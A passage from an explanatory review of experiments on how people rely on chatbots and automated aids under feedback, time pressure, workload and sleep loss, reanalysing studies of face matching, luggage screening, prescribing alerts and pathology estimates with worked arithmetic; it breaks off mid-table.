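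Students who examined the arguments carefully should have found true claims more convincing than false ones. In two other experiments by Jones and colleagues, students did so on the first question they discussed, about which they had been confident. When the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84 percent of the time if it was right and 57 percent if it was wrong. On the last question, which the researchers had chosen because the students were very unsure of it, true claims were no more convincing than false ones. Students who knew little about a question had nothing to test the argument against, like the fraud reviewer with the payment to Tallinn.

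Jones and colleagues also varied feedback without paying anyone for accuracy, which helps to interpret Shaw and Nave's third experiment. In the 420-student experiment, the chatbot had been either right on all four earlier questions or wrong on all four. Among students who discussed the questions and learned the correct answer each time, 67 percent gave in to the previously reliable chatbot on the last question and 21 percent to the unreliable one. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. So feedback can make people more selective about relying on a chatbot, even without payment. Reliance also tended to start high and fall only when students saw the chatbot make mistakes, as expected under the trust account if people trust chatbots by default.

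In a further experiment, students accepted advice from a chatbot 83 percent of the time and from another participant 65 percent. The human advisers wrote their own arguments, which may have been worse than the chatbot's, so the result does not refute Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues' view that a human adviser who gave the same answers as a chatbot would be about as influential.

### Saying "I don't know"

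A supervisor who is unsure about a case can often leave it undecided or pass it to someone else. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would have preferred not to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, criticise this omission and address it in five experiments with 3,132 people.

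Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could leave any question blank or write that they did not know. Some could also get advice from a language model that nearly always answered these questions wrongly. In three of the experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that people declined to answer.

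| Participants | No money, no AI | No money, with AI | Money, no AI | Money, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 314 | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 310 | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 812 | 17 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| 843 | 32 | 2 | 41 | 8 |
| 853 | 35 | 1 | 39 | 7 |

In the last experiment, people saw the advice without asking for it, and the effect was just as large. Few people have a strong hunch about a cartoon turtle, so those who would otherwise have left the question blank were not merely agreeing with an answer they already had in mind. When no money was at stake, people got 27.5 percent of the questions right without AI and 9.2 percent with it, so the advice must also have displaced correct answers that some people knew or would have guessed.

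Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. In the 812-person experiment, those with both AI and money at stake were 73.5 percent confident on average. At that confidence, answering is the better bet, with an expected gain of about 5 cents a question (0.735 × 10 − 0.265 × 10). They got only 17 percent right and lost about 6 cents a question, while people without AI lost about 1 cent. Their mistake may have been trusting the AI too much rather than thinking too little. They also could not check an answer without finding the film or searching online, and the researchers did not record whether anyone did.

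Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the advice, felt that having an answer made it less risky to commit themselves, or stopped thinking because the answer was fluent. In the same experiment, putting money at stake reduced the number of times people asked for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six, and raised the share of correct answers among people with access to AI from 10 to 17 percent. The advice was the same either way, so some people who followed it with no money at stake could probably have done better on their own.

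## Experiments that vary time pressure

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people under time pressure did not follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often than people with unlimited time. Experiments on time pressure with automated aids have had mixed results, partly because researchers use the word "reliance" for three different outcomes: how often people follow the aid, how little they check before deciding, and how often they accept its errors.

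A deadline can change how much people check an automated aid, how often they follow it, or how many of its errors they accept, without changing the other two. Suppose an airport screener usually examines most of each X-ray image and agrees with her aid on 80 bags in 100. In a rush she examines only half of each image, but she still agrees on 80 because the parts she skipped contained nothing of interest. She has checked less without following the aid more. If she instead agrees on 90 bags, and the aid was right about all ten of the extra ones, she has followed it more without accepting any more errors.

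Many experimenters mainly report overall accuracy, which depends on the quality of the aid as well as on how much people follow it. If time pressure makes people follow an aid more, their accuracy will tend to rise when the aid is good and fall when it is poor.

### Following the aid

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an aid that was either highly reliable or not. People under time pressure depended on the aid more than people who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This greater dependence improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

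Stephen Rice and David Keller published a related experiment the same year. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) reports that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply, and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy, presumably because people could find those themselves and had less to gain by complying.

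*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, another follow-up, involved 72 students and an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. Always following such an aid produces one error in 20, a rate that a hurried person searching alone would struggle to match. In experiments like these, a deadline can help just by discouraging people from overruling an aid that is better at the task than they are.

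Time pressure may lead people to follow an aid more often without making them more willing to defer to it. Their first answers get worse when time is short, so they disagree with an accurate aid more often. Suppose people switch to the aid's answer in 40 percent of disagreements, whether or not they are rushed. With plenty of time, they disagree with the aid in 35 cases out of 100 and switch in 14 (0.4 × 35). Under time pressure, they disagree in 45 cases and switch in 18 (0.4 × 45). A researcher who counted only the switches would report a rise of more than a quarter, even though people deferred in the same share of disagreements.

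Something like this probably happened in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), in which 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Each of the 78 pairs stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, after which people could take as long as they liked to answer. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and gave their own final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system would be right 92.3 percent of the time.

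| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

(The figures for first answers follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.)

People changed significantly more decisions after two seconds' viewing than after ten. Hua and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the system, but they also point out that people's first answers were worse under pressure, which gave them more opportunities to switch. The table allows a rough check. Because the system was nearly always right, most disagreements began with a wrong first answer. At ten seconds, 32.4 percent of first answers were wrong, and people changed about 46 decisions for every 100 wrong first answers. At two seconds, those figures were 37.2 percent and about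 48. So people were barely more willing to defer under pressure, and most of the additional switching probably occurred because they disagreed with the system more often.

### How much people check

Hua's participants could not look at the photographs again once they had seen the system's verdict, so the experiment did not measure checking. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured it directly. They had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with either 5 or 10 seconds for each image. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second before it turned grey. They then uncovered parts of it by moving a small window with the mouse, and the computer recorded how much they uncovered. For half of the 240 images, an aid announced beforehand whether the bag contained a weapon. The aid was right 85 percent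 of the time, and most of its mistakes were false alarms.

Time pressure mainly shortened the search of harmless bags. People could stop searching as soon as they found a weapon, so they uncovered about as much of the image of a bag with a weapon under either deadline. If they found none, they had to decide when they had seen enough. With a ten-second deadline, they uncovered 22.7 percentage points more of a harmless bag than of one with a weapon. With five seconds, the difference was 16.8 points. They partly made up for the lost time by searching faster, but accuracy still fell from 90.4 to 83.7 percent, apparently more from missed weapons than from false alarms. Some of these misses may have been unfinished searches, since the experimenters counted a missing answer as "no weapon".

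People also searched less of a harmless bag when they had the aid. If time pressure had made them rely on it more, the aid should have reduced their searching more at five seconds than at ten. Rieger and colleagues found no such pattern in how much people searched, how quickly they answered or how accurate they were.

Hurried people did take a shortcut, which was to rely on where weapons usually appeared. In each half of the session, 70 percent of the weapons were in one quarter of the image. With five seconds, people were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere, while with ten seconds the location made no difference. The quick answers that dual-process theory expects under time pressure seem to have come more from people's own experience here than from the aid.

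Participants had little reason to rely on this aid, since on average they were right 88.3 percent of the time without it and 86.3 percent with it. The researchers also excluded three people, all from the five-second group, who in the second half of the session had either given no answers or decided without uncovering any of the image. Anyone who decided without looking while the aid was on may have been following it, so excluding these people could have hidden the most extreme reliance.

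Rieger and Manzey's later study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, used a highly reliable aid. People searched a simulated medical image for target letters, again by uncovering it with the mouse. Without the aid, time pressure made them worse at distinguishing images with a target from those without. With the aid, time pressure did no detectable harm to their decisions. People searched less when they were hurried and also when they had the aid, but the aid made up for the missing search.

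Rieger and Manzey conclude that people followed the aid without checking its recommendations thoroughly. But people must have overruled it on some images, because they always performed worse than the aid, and they would have matched it by following it every time. They may have only partly searched those images.

A shorter search is good evidence that people checked less, but weak evidence that they thought differently. Someone with five seconds cannot carry out a ten-second search, however carefully she thinks. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues looked for changes in both behaviour and strategy among participants who acted as planners, matching missiles to missions with less time towards the end. Under time pressure, the planners used the automation more often, but the researchers found no significant shift in how they solved the problem. The planners may have reasoned as before while handing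 the same steps to the software more often, which in Shaw and Nave's terms would be offloading rather than surrender.

### Advice before or after a first look

The screeners in the 2021 experiment saw the aid's advice before they saw the bag. Rieger and Manzey tested both orders in another luggage-screening study, published in 2022. People had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray and worked with a highly reliable aid, a less reliable aid or no aid.

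In the first of the two experiments, people who had an aid saw its advice before they inspected the image. Time pressure made people's decisions worse whether or not they had an aid. In the second, people with an aid inspected the image first, then saw the advice and made a final decision. Time pressure worsened decisions only for people who had no aid.

One possible explanation is that someone who searches the bag before seeing the advice knows how sure she is of her own answer. She can keep that answer if she clearly saw a knife, and take the aid's answer if time ran out while she was still searching a cluttered bag. Someone who sees the advice first has to decide how much to trust it before she knows how difficult the bag is. If the advice is "no threat", she may also stop searching too soon.

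The face-matching results fit this explanation. Hua's participants gave their own answer before they saw the system's verdict, and they switched mostly when they were unsure. Time pressure also affected their final answers less than their first ones, with the accuracy gap between two and ten seconds' viewing falling from 4.8 points before the verdict to 2.2 points after it. But Rieger and Manzey tested the two orders in separate experiments, so something other than the order may have contributed to the difference in their results. Giving advice second also adds a step to the decision, and the extra time may itself help someone in a hurry.

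Neither of their experiments found the overall benefit from time pressure that Rice and his colleagues had reported, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The 2021 paper suggests that the results differ because the earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, which might have forced people to depend on the aid. A screener with 4.5 seconds can still search part of a bag and form an opinion, which she may then prefer to the aid's better advice.

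Later papers disagree about what the 2022 study found. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, say that people in the study agreed with many incorrect recommendations, and cite it as a sign that time pressure may increase overreliance. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, cite it for the opposite finding, that people relied less on the system when time was short. The study's main results concern the quality of people's decisions and do not establish either claim. Salatino's description also omits the second experiment, in which an aid removed the harm caused by time pressure.

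### Accepting the aid's errors

Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* gives the clearest sign that time pressure makes people accept more errors. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice about the best uncrewed vehicle for each of a series of missions. With 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and felt a heavier workload. Lower accuracy could mean that they accepted more wrong advice, rejected more right advice, or both. But according to Salatino and colleagues, people noticed fewer of the aid's errors under the shorter deadline.

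Tatasciore and Loft also varied how much information the aid gave about its recommendations. More information helped people use the aid accurately, but it did not protect them from the effects of the shorter deadline. This would make sense if people needed time to read the information and work out what it implied.

Hua and colleagues found no significant rise in accepted errors as viewing time shortened. When the system gave a wrong verdict, some people switched to it from a correct answer. This reduced the share of correct answers by 31 percent of its original level after ten seconds' viewing, 45 percent after five and 44 percent after two. The pattern broadly matches the researchers' prediction, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time. With so few chances for each person to accept an error, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

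The two tasks also differ in ways that might matter. Few people have an instant hunch about which of several vehicles suits a mission, and comparing them takes a series of steps that a deadline can interrupt. In the face task, people had already answered when they saw the system's verdict, and they could no longer see the photographs. They had only their memory and confidence to judge the verdict by, so accepting a wrong one is hardly overreliance. When the system was wrong, people who had called their first answer a guess switched to its verdict on 33 percent of pairs, while those who had been definitely sure switched on under 7 percent.

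Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers decide, within 4 or 15 seconds, whether a simulated drone should attack. An AI advised them on some of the decisions. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility for their decisions at an average of 70.8 under the short deadline and 73.3 under the long one. They also felt less responsible with the AI (69.1) than without it (75.2).

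Salatino and colleagues think the deadline's effect supports the idea that time pressure can lead to overreliance. But people can feel less responsible for a hurried decision without having followed anyone's advice. The researchers reported no effect of time pressure on how often people attacked, and the number of attacks would be a poor measure of reliance anyway. If the AI recommended attacking in some scenarios and holding back in others, people could have followed it more often without changing the total.

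### The pull of the advice

A count of accepted errors does not measure how far advice shifts a person's estimate of a quantity. *Stuck on Suggestions* gives a fuller analysis of an experiment that Rosbach and colleagues first described in 2024. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI, a working model, was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

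The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the level that a type of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI advice (about 7 percent), an expert who had been correct in the first round gave a wrong answer that matched the AI's. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each. In another 29 cases, the AI's advice led an expert to correct a wrong estimate.

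The 7 percent is a share of all the aided estimates, including those on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The share must be higher among the estimates on which the AI could have misled the expert. If the countdown left experts with fewer correct first estimates to overturn, the rate at which they overturned them could have been somewhat higher under pressure, even though the two counts were equal.

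To measure the pull of the advice itself, researchers use the weight of advice:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If an expert first says 20 percent, the AI says 40 and she settles on 30, the weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her initial estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the advice completely. Moving away from the advice, to 10 percent, would give a weight of −0.5, and going past it, to 50, would give 1.5. The weight is undefined when the initial estimate and the advice are identical.

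Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

The vertical bars mean only the size of each difference counts. The expert who moved from 20 to 30 still scores 0.5. But the one who moved away from the advice, from 20 to 10, now scores 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards it.

On this measure, the average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. The experts therefore gave the AI's estimate about as much weight as their own. This may have been reasonable, because moving halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice generally is, although people usually move only about 30 percent of the way.

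Experts can give the AI's advice more weight while the number of overturned judgments stays the same. Suppose an expert correctly rates an image at 15 percent, below the 25 percent threshold, and the AI's estimate is 50 percent. If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48, her final estimate would be about 32 percent. With a weight of 0.54, it would be about 34 percent. Both are above the threshold, so the researchers would count one overturned judgment in either case.

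In the overturned cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* interprets this as a more severe form of automation bias. But the advice's influence seems to have grown too little to explain the difference, since in the example the growth moved the final estimate by only two points. With 19 cases in each condition and widely scattered errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

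The two-week gap is a more serious problem. The weight of advice measures the AI's influence correctly only if people would have repeated their first estimate without advice, but experts often give different estimates for the same image. Suppose someone first says 50 percent, the AI says 30, and two weeks later she says 35, as she would have without the AI. Her weight of advice is (35 − 50) / (30 − 50) = 0.75, although the advice had no influence.

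Time pressure could exaggerate this problem. Without the AI, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 15.3 points under the countdown and 13.6 points when there was no countdown. The worse a first estimate is, the further a fresh one is likely to move from it, often toward the AI's estimate if that is roughly right. Some of the 38 overturned judgments may also have been ordinary changes of mind, especially on images close to the threshold. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without the AI, which would have shown how much the experts vary on their own. Hua's participants gave their two answers to each pair in the same sitting, without seeing the photographs again in between, so their changes are much easier to attribute to the advice.

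Earlier research on how strongly advice influences people under time pressure is also mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with less time stayed closer to an AI's predictions of students' performance. It also cites a study of consumers' price judgments in which time pressure had no significant effect.

### When following the aid is the better choice

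When a question has only two possible answers and a person disagrees with her aid, one of them must be right. If they make mistakes independently, the more accurate of the two is more likely to be right. Suppose the aid is right 85 percent of the time and the person, when she has time to look properly, is right 90 percent of the time. In 13.5 cases out of 100 she is right and the aid is wrong (0.90 × 0.15), and in 8.5 the aid is right and she is wrong (0.10 × 0.85). She is right in 61 percent of the disagreements, so she should generally keep her own answer.

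Now suppose that hurrying cuts her accuracy to 80 percent. She is right and the aid wrong in 12 cases, and she is wrong and the aid right in 17, so she is right in only 41 percent of their disagreements. Unless she has other evidence that the aid has made a mistake, she should now defer to it. Following the aid more under time pressure can therefore be sensible as well as miserly.

Hua's participants would have done better to defer to the system much more often. Following it every time would have made them right on 92.3 percent of the pairs, but even with its help they averaged below 80 percent at every viewing time. They under-relied on it even when they felt certain. First answers they called definite were wrong 26 percent of the time. Even if every definite answer had been right whenever the system was wrong, those answers would have been right in only about one in five disagreements with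 it.

In the 2021 luggage experiment, deferring more to the aid would have done little to improve accuracy. At five seconds, people were right 83.7 percent of the time, with and without the aid combined, and the aid was right 85 percent of the time. But the aid was more reliable when it reported no weapon. In each set of 60 bags, half of which contained a weapon, it missed one weapon and raised eight false alarms, so its "no weapon" verdicts were right 22 times out of 23 and its "weapon" verdicts 29 times out of 37. A hurried screener who knew this could do well by accepting most of the "no weapon" verdicts and spending her time on the other bags.

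The harm each mistake would do matters too, so a screener may be right to search a bag for a gun even when the aid has probably cleared it correctly. A supervisor who always follows the aid will never catch its errors, even if each decision to follow it is sensible on its own.

A time limit on each case leaves little room for this kind of judgment, because people cannot save time on an easy case and spend it on a hard one. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines usually come from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each. The fraud reviewer with 120 payments in a day has the same kind of deadline. Hua and colleagues suggest setting one time limit for the whole set of faces instead, and cite earlier research in which an overall limit could do more harm than a limit on each trial.

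## Experiments that vary workload

A heavy workload can interfere with checking even when there is no deadline. Experimenters raise workload by giving people extra tasks or by making their existing task harder. Some have instead kept people awake all night, which reduces their capacity to do the work without changing the work itself.

Researchers mostly measure workload by asking people about it. In the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, people rate aspects of their experience such as mental demand, time pressure and effort. Researchers can also add a small second task, such as clicking on an icon as soon as it appears. People who have little attention to spare from the main job tend to click late. But people may also click late because they care more about the main job, and ratings reflect only the load that people notice.

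### One task or several

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In four half-hour sessions on a desktop flight simulation, 40 participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants were supposed to catch. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

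After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

People could monitor the automation well, but often didn't when they had other work. This fits the attentional account in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. But workload cannot be the whole explanation, because people whose automation varied in reliability had the same three tasks and still caught more failures. They evidently had some capacity left for monitoring. Complacency also didn't depend on a good record, since it occurred among people whose automation was consistently poor.

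The extra tasks also made people look away from the gauges. Someone following a target with a joystick cannot read a gauge elsewhere on the screen, even with working memory to spare. The experiment therefore does not show whether people lacked the capacity to think about the gauges or just looked at them less.

### More medicines to check

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, made a task harder without adding a second one alongside it. In their experiment, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree each prescribed for nine invented patients. Every patient's list included one medicine unsafe for that patient. The simple cases had three medicines and three other facts to consider, such as an allergy or a test result, while the complex cases had eight medicines and nine other facts. In some simple cases, the software also interrupted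 students while they were reading about a drug and made them calculate a dose.

The prescribing software gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. When alerts were incorrect, the software gave no warning about the unsafe medicine and warned against a safe one. The researchers had told students that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them in the built-in drug reference.

| | Missed the unsafe medicine: no alerts | Missed it: correct alerts | Missed it: incorrect alerts | Left out a safe medicine after a false alert |
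|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple cases with an interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complex cases | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Incorrect alerts did a lot of harm in every kind of case, but neither complexity nor interruptions increased that harm. The interruptions may have been harmless because half-finished orders stayed on the screen and students could take as long as they liked to resume them. The fraud reviewer who forgets what she was comparing when a message arrives has no such reminder.

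The test of complexity was also fairly weak, because students missed nearly half of the unsafe medicines in simple cases even without alerts, and did hardly any worse in complex ones. Lyell and colleagues contrast this with a 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored either dials with the danger zones marked or plain numbers whose limits they had to remember. People did worse with the numbers. A harder task may impair performance more when people have to remember the extra information.

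Complexity did affect how much the students checked. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed logs of the drug reference from the same experiment. When students used the reference, they spent 33.6 percent of their time reading it in simple cases and 19.5 percent in complex ones. The median simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the median complex case 5 minutes 25 seconds, so students spent very roughly 55 seconds reading for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight, or 18 seconds per medicine compared with 8. But they were about equally likely to open the entry for the unsafe medicine in both kinds of case.

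People with more to do checked less thoroughly but did not accept more wrong advice. One reason may be that reading the reference often did not help. Of the students who opened the entry that contradicted a false alert, 45.9 percent still left out the safe medicine. If students often took in little of what they read, reading faster would not lead to many more wrong decisions.

### Overloaded or saving effort?

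If the students made mistakes because they had run out of capacity, those who missed the unsafe medicine should have been under a heavier load than those who caught it. If they were withholding effort, their load should have been lighter, because they were doing less. In a separate 2018 analysis, summarised in the 2019 paper, Lyell's team found that students who missed the unsafe medicine were under a lighter load. Students who left out a safe medicine because of a false alert were under about the same load as those who did not.

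Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera consider their findings consistent with the cognitive miser explanation. That seems right for missed medicines, but the lighter load might result from the mistake rather than indicate its cause. A student who spots a dangerous combination of drugs has to work out which one to leave out, while one who misses it carries on to the next prescription. The equal loads for false alerts do not favour either explanation.

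The students also had no deadline and no other patients waiting. Staff on a real ward are much more likely to be overloaded, so the experiment shows that people can make these mistakes without being overloaded, but it doesn't show that overload is harmless.

### After a night without sleep

Sleep loss should be a good test of the capacity explanation, because tired people have less attention for the same job. Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey published such a test in 2011, using the simulated space capsule from Manzey's other research. Thirty-two engineering students each worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. An aid diagnosed faults correctly until late in the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Half of the students received this diagnosis during the day and half at night.

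Tired students checked the aid more carefully. At night they opened 97 percent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis and spent 22.7 seconds on each fault, compared with 92 percent and 19.6 seconds during the day. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day accepted it, compared with one of 16 at night. Those seven had opened an average of 61.5 percent of the necessary readings, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them.

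This care had drawbacks. The students rated the night session as more effortful and responded more slowly to a small side task. Those whose aid normally carried out the repairs also had more trouble at night when they had to return to working without it.

A simple shortage of capacity should have led to less checking, and a strict miser would hardly work harder when effort came less easily. The result fits a motivated tactician, who takes more care because she knows she is likely to slip. The researchers suggest that checking may have helped students stay awake, in which case the effect might occur mainly in jobs with time to spare. The students had only six or seven faults in each 40-minute block and could neglect the side task without serious consequences, while a tired nurse on a busy ward may have nothing she can safely neglect. Each student received just one wrong diagnosis, so the difference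 in accepted errors amounts to only six students.

### Switching the automation on

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the pilots tracked a target, managed resources, monitored a system and handled communications. They could hand any task to automation whenever they wanted, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance on a task slipped. The automation was about 70 percent accurate in two trials and 90 percent in the other two.

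The pilots used the automation about equally at both levels of accuracy. They were more likely to follow prompts when they felt busy. Their workload ratings averaged 20.78 when they followed a prompt and 15.85 when they did not. Their stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it.

Pilots in this experiment followed a prompt by switching the automation on, not by accepting a wrong answer, so the result provides evidence about reliance but little evidence about overreliance. Accepting help when busy was probably sensible, because pilots scored about one point higher for every additional 10 percent of the time they used the automation. They didn't report a lower workload when they used it more, perhaps because they kept watching it.

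The link between pilots' workload ratings and their use of the automation is also only a correlation. The experimenters varied the order of easy and hard periods, but this did not affect how much pilots used the automation. A pilot might have both rated her workload as high and accepted help because she was struggling, even if feeling busy did not change how she made decisions.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found a similar gap between a task's actual and perceived difficulty. In one experiment, people detected hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed only between the easiest and the hardest. In a follow-up, perceived workload did influence how much people used automation. People also used it more when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. Difficult work may therefore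 increase reliance partly by making people doubt their own ability, rather than by leaving them unable to think.

The study found no difference between 70 and 90 percent accuracy, but with only 17 pilots, this is weak evidence that accuracy didn't matter. If 9 of the 17 had used the more accurate automation more, the true share among all such pilots could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percent. Sixteen of the 17 were men, and the pilots may not be typical of people who supervise machines in other jobs. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the pilots considered both levels good enough. They may also not have noticed the difference, since each trial was short and they had to attend to four tasks.

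### Too little to do

Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, argue that too little work can be at least as harmful as too much. They cite several driving-simulator studies in which automation generally lowered people's workload, yet they coped worse with a failure when the car had been driving itself than when they had been driving it. If Young and Stanton are right, workload can't be harmful only because it uses up capacity, since people with almost nothing to do should then be the best supervisors.

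Most theories of attention assume that a person's capacity stays about the same from one task to the next. Young and Stanton propose that it shrinks when demand falls. Suppose an emergency takes 70 units of attention. A driver who has been steering through traffic has 90 units available and can cope. The same driver could not cope if her capacity had shrunk to 40 while the car drove itself.

Their evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which they divided the number of correct answers people gave on a second task by the time they spent looking at it. People gave fewer correct answers per second of looking when the main task was less demanding, whereas the rate should have stayed about the same if capacity were fixed. For example, someone might give 30 correct answers in 60 seconds of looking when the main task is demanding, and only 24 in the same time when it is easy. But people with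 time to spare have less reason to hurry, so they may have looked at the second task for longer than they needed to, which would lower the ratio without any loss of capacity.

If Young and Stanton are right, the second-task method of measuring workload can also mislead. Suppose researchers assume that everyone has 100 units of capacity, and an easy main task takes 40. If a person's capacity has shrunk to 70, she has only 30 units left for the second task, and the researchers wrongly conclude that the main task takes 70.

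The 1993 flight simulation does not fit this proposal well. People who only had to monitor presumably had the lightest workload, yet they caught failures very efficiently. Perhaps half an hour was too short for their attention to fade, or perhaps monitoring kept them occupied because it was their whole job.

Dual-process theory can explain poor supervision on both busy and quiet shifts, but in different ways. A busy supervisor lacks the working memory to check the automation, while an idle one has plenty but, as a cognitive miser, has little reason to use it when nothing is happening on the screen. Because the theory can explain poor checking at either extreme, it is harder to test, and researchers would need to measure effort separately from errors.

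Young and Stanton want to explain the same failures without appealing to effort or motivation. A warning could help distinguish the explanations. Telling an idle driver that the automation is about to fail should improve her response immediately if she has only been saving effort, but if her capacity has shrunk, she should still respond badly until it recovers. The test would work only if recovery took longer than the few seconds she needs to react to the warning.

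### Learning about the aid while busy

Workload might also affect supervision by limiting what people learn about the machine. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which students classified ships with an automated aid. After each decision, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In most versions of the task, the aid's accuracy changed without warning. The students' estimates moved slowly towards the true figure and never fully reached it. The aid's most recent performance had a large effect on these estimates.

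One of the models that Strickland and colleagues tested, the delta rule, describes this kind of learning with a simple equation:

new estimate = old estimate + *r* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *r* is the learning rate. If someone with a learning rate of 0.1 has an estimate of 0.90 and the aid makes a mistake, her new estimate is 0.90 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.90) = 0.81.

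A busy person who checks fewer answers sees fewer outcomes. In one version of the ship task, the aid's accuracy fell from 95 to 55 percent. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between a person's estimate of the aid's accuracy and the true figure shrinks by a tenth, on average, with each outcome she sees. If she sees all of the next 20 outcomes, her estimate falls from 95 to about 60 percent. If she is busy and checks only one answer in five, she sees four outcomes, and her estimate falls only to about 81 percent.

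It could be worse if she assumes that every answer she didn't check was right. She would then count four-fifths of the aid's answers as successes without checking them, along with 55 percent of the rest, so her estimate of its accuracy would settle at about 91 percent (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.55). She would think the aid was wrong 9 percent of the time when the true figure was 45 percent. On the cost-benefit account, she would put the value of a check at a fifth of its true value. She might therefore skip a check even after weighing the decision carefully, and would then count the unchecked answer as another success.

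The ship experiments cannot show whether busy people learn less in this way, because the researchers did not vary workload and gave students feedback after every decision. Researchers could test this directly by giving busy and less busy people the same aid, showing them outcomes only when they check, and asking them how accurate the aid is. They could then remove the extra tasks. If people who had been busy still overestimated the aid and checked it too little, their earlier workload would be affecting their decisions through their beliefs about the aid, even though they now had the time and attention to think.

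## Experiments that try to make people think before accepting

If people accept a machine's answers unchecked because checking takes effort, they should accept fewer wrong ones when something makes them think first or when checking becomes easier. Researchers have tried both by making people answer before seeing the advice, making them wait for it, asking for written reasons, warning them about errors, and redesigning displays so that mistakes are easier to spot.

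When people accept fewer wrong answers under one of these measures, they may be judging the advice better or just rejecting more of it. Suppose the fraud software makes 100 recommendations to block or release a payment, and 80 are right. The table shows the reviewer's usual results and two invented results of a new measure.

| | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
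|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 72 | 14 | 78 |
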